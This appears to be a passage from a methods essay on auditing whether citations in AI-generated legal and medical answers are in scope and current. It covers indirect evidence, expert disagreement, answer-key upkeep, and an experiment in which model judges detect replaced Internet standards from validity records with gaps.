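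Time can also make good evidence indirect. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. After the virus changed, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized it much less well. The WHO's guideline panel concluded that the original trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the antibodies. An answer that cited those trials for a patient with a newer variant would have accurate citations but a scope error.

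The same study can also be direct evidence for one question and indirect evidence for another, which suggests a third kind of pair. In a trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden, inviting people to a colonoscopy reduced their risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, but many never had the procedure. The 18% figure is relevant to a health ministry planning a program of invitations, but a patient who intends to have the colonoscopy needs the effect on people who have one. One analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that effect as a 45% reduction, though with a greater risk of bias.

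The protocol could count a study as in scope if a reviewer would not lower its rating for indirectness. Otherwise, the answer would have to say how the patients or conditions differ. Guyatt and colleagues argue that even very uncertain indirect evidence is better than none, and they describe a guideline on pancreatitis in children that used evidence from adults and acknowledged the limitation. But they also cite a study in which most of the recommendations that guideline panels had labeled "expert opinion" were actually based on indirect evidence.

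GRADE rates evidence about treatment effects. Whether a Korean definition of obesity applies to an American patient is a different kind of question, closer to jurisdiction in law.

### When experts disagree about scope

Some citations will remain in dispute even with a perfect record of each document's status. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses the official index of Internet standards, which distinguishes documents that replace an older one from those that only update it. One update introduced a new version of a protocol. All four model judges treated the older document as replaced, although the index lists it as in force. The researchers acknowledge that a reader looking for the document that specifies the protocol might reasonably prefer the new one.

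An auditor can have two experts score scope independently, publish their agreement rate for scope separately, and report the scope rate with a range. In the invented audit, suppose the experts disagreed about 12 of the 171 supported citations and a third expert accepted six of them. The scope rate is 80.1%, but it would be 76.6% if all 12 were out of scope and 83.6% if all were in scope. When courts disagree on a question, the answer key should accept either source if the answer mentions the dispute.

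### When the question leaves out a fact

If the tenant doesn't say when the email went out, the best response may be to ask. That question contains no citation, so it isn't counted in the scope rate, and a system that guesses correctly could look better than one that asks.

The answer key needs to record the expected kind of response for each question, as Liang and colleagues do. A system should pass if it asks for the fact that decides which rule applies, or if it gives the rule for each possibility with its dates. The test can include each question twice, once with the fact and once without it, so that a system can't score well by always asking. Asking for a date the user has already given would count as a failure.

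### Errors that do not change the result

Some scope errors are harmless to the user. The Thai study found this where an amendment had changed only the wording of a law, such as by replacing "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in the rule that a divorcing couple divides its marital property equally.

These errors still count, but the auditor should add a second label showing whether the governing source would have changed the answer. In the worked example, if it would have done so for 20 of the 34 out-of-scope citations, the report could give that number next to the scope rate.

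A person with legal training has to judge whether an amendment changed the rule or only its wording. Software can measure how much of the text changed, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its legal effect. An amendment to Thailand's bankruptcy law replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115". This small edit removed a protection for some buyers of a bankrupt person's property and changed the answer to one of the test questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that changes of rule lowered scores even when the edit was small, while changes of wording had almost no effect even when the edit was large.

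They also say that their citation score does not register the use of the wrong version. The score compares section numbers, so it can't detect the version directly, but their figures show less contrast between the citation and answer scores than they suggest. Where the rule had changed, using today's text lowered the answer score by 0.45 on a scale of 10 and the citation score by 0.04 on a scale of 1, nearly the same proportion of each scale.

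### Can a model judge do the scoring?

A model judge would need the validity record to score scope. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when that record has gaps. They wrote answers citing 48 Internet standards that later standards had replaced, and gave the judges the title, date and abstract of each old standard and its replacement. When the judges also had a correct record, each one caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

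The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record with gaps | Record with gaps and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

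Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with none. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. The warning helped three of the judges a lot but brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 older standards that a later document had updated but not replaced, up from none with the incomplete record alone.

The sample is small, though the drop also appeared when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements. Other material may be harder for the judges, because a contract amendment may look nothing like the original, whereas a new Internet standard often repeats the old one's title and much of its abstract.

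These results suggest that ordinary software can look up the dates, since a model judge given a correct record added nothing to a lookup. The model judge could then read the texts of sources whose status is unknown and pass suspicious ones to a person. It should never treat a missing entry as proof that a source is in force.

Before relying on a judge model, the auditor should also test it with pairs of questions, one about a date after the cited document was replaced and one about a date before. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B objected to old documents regardless of the date in question. It caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of the same 48 when the question concerned a date before the replacement and the citations were correct.

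The judge should also have to give a reason. Claude Opus 4.5 found fault with 19 of 48 answers that correctly cited the new standard, but it never claimed that the standard was out of date. Counting all its objections would have made it look far worse at judging validity than it was. Reasons matter for law too, since the judge in the German study agreed least with the human expert on whether an answer had identified the right provisions.

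### Keeping the answer key current

A test for outdated sources can go out of date as the law changes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked the civil law part of their earlier benchmark, which they had built on 2024 law. Two years later, 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the current text, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. For their tax questions, they had used only recent rulings that matched the latest law. None of those citations had gone out of date, but this approach left them with only 50 questions.

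Stating the governing date in the question removes most of this problem. The answer to "Could the tenant object by email on 20 February 2025?" should be the same in 2030, but the answer to "Can a tenant object by email?" may have changed. A legislature can still change the law retroactively, and a court can reject an earlier reading of it, so the auditor should recheck the validity record before each round of testing and publish the date of the check.

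When dated questions stay valid for years, models may learn the answers from published copies. The Thai researchers keep their 500 test questions private and hold another 672 cases in reserve to use if the questions leak.
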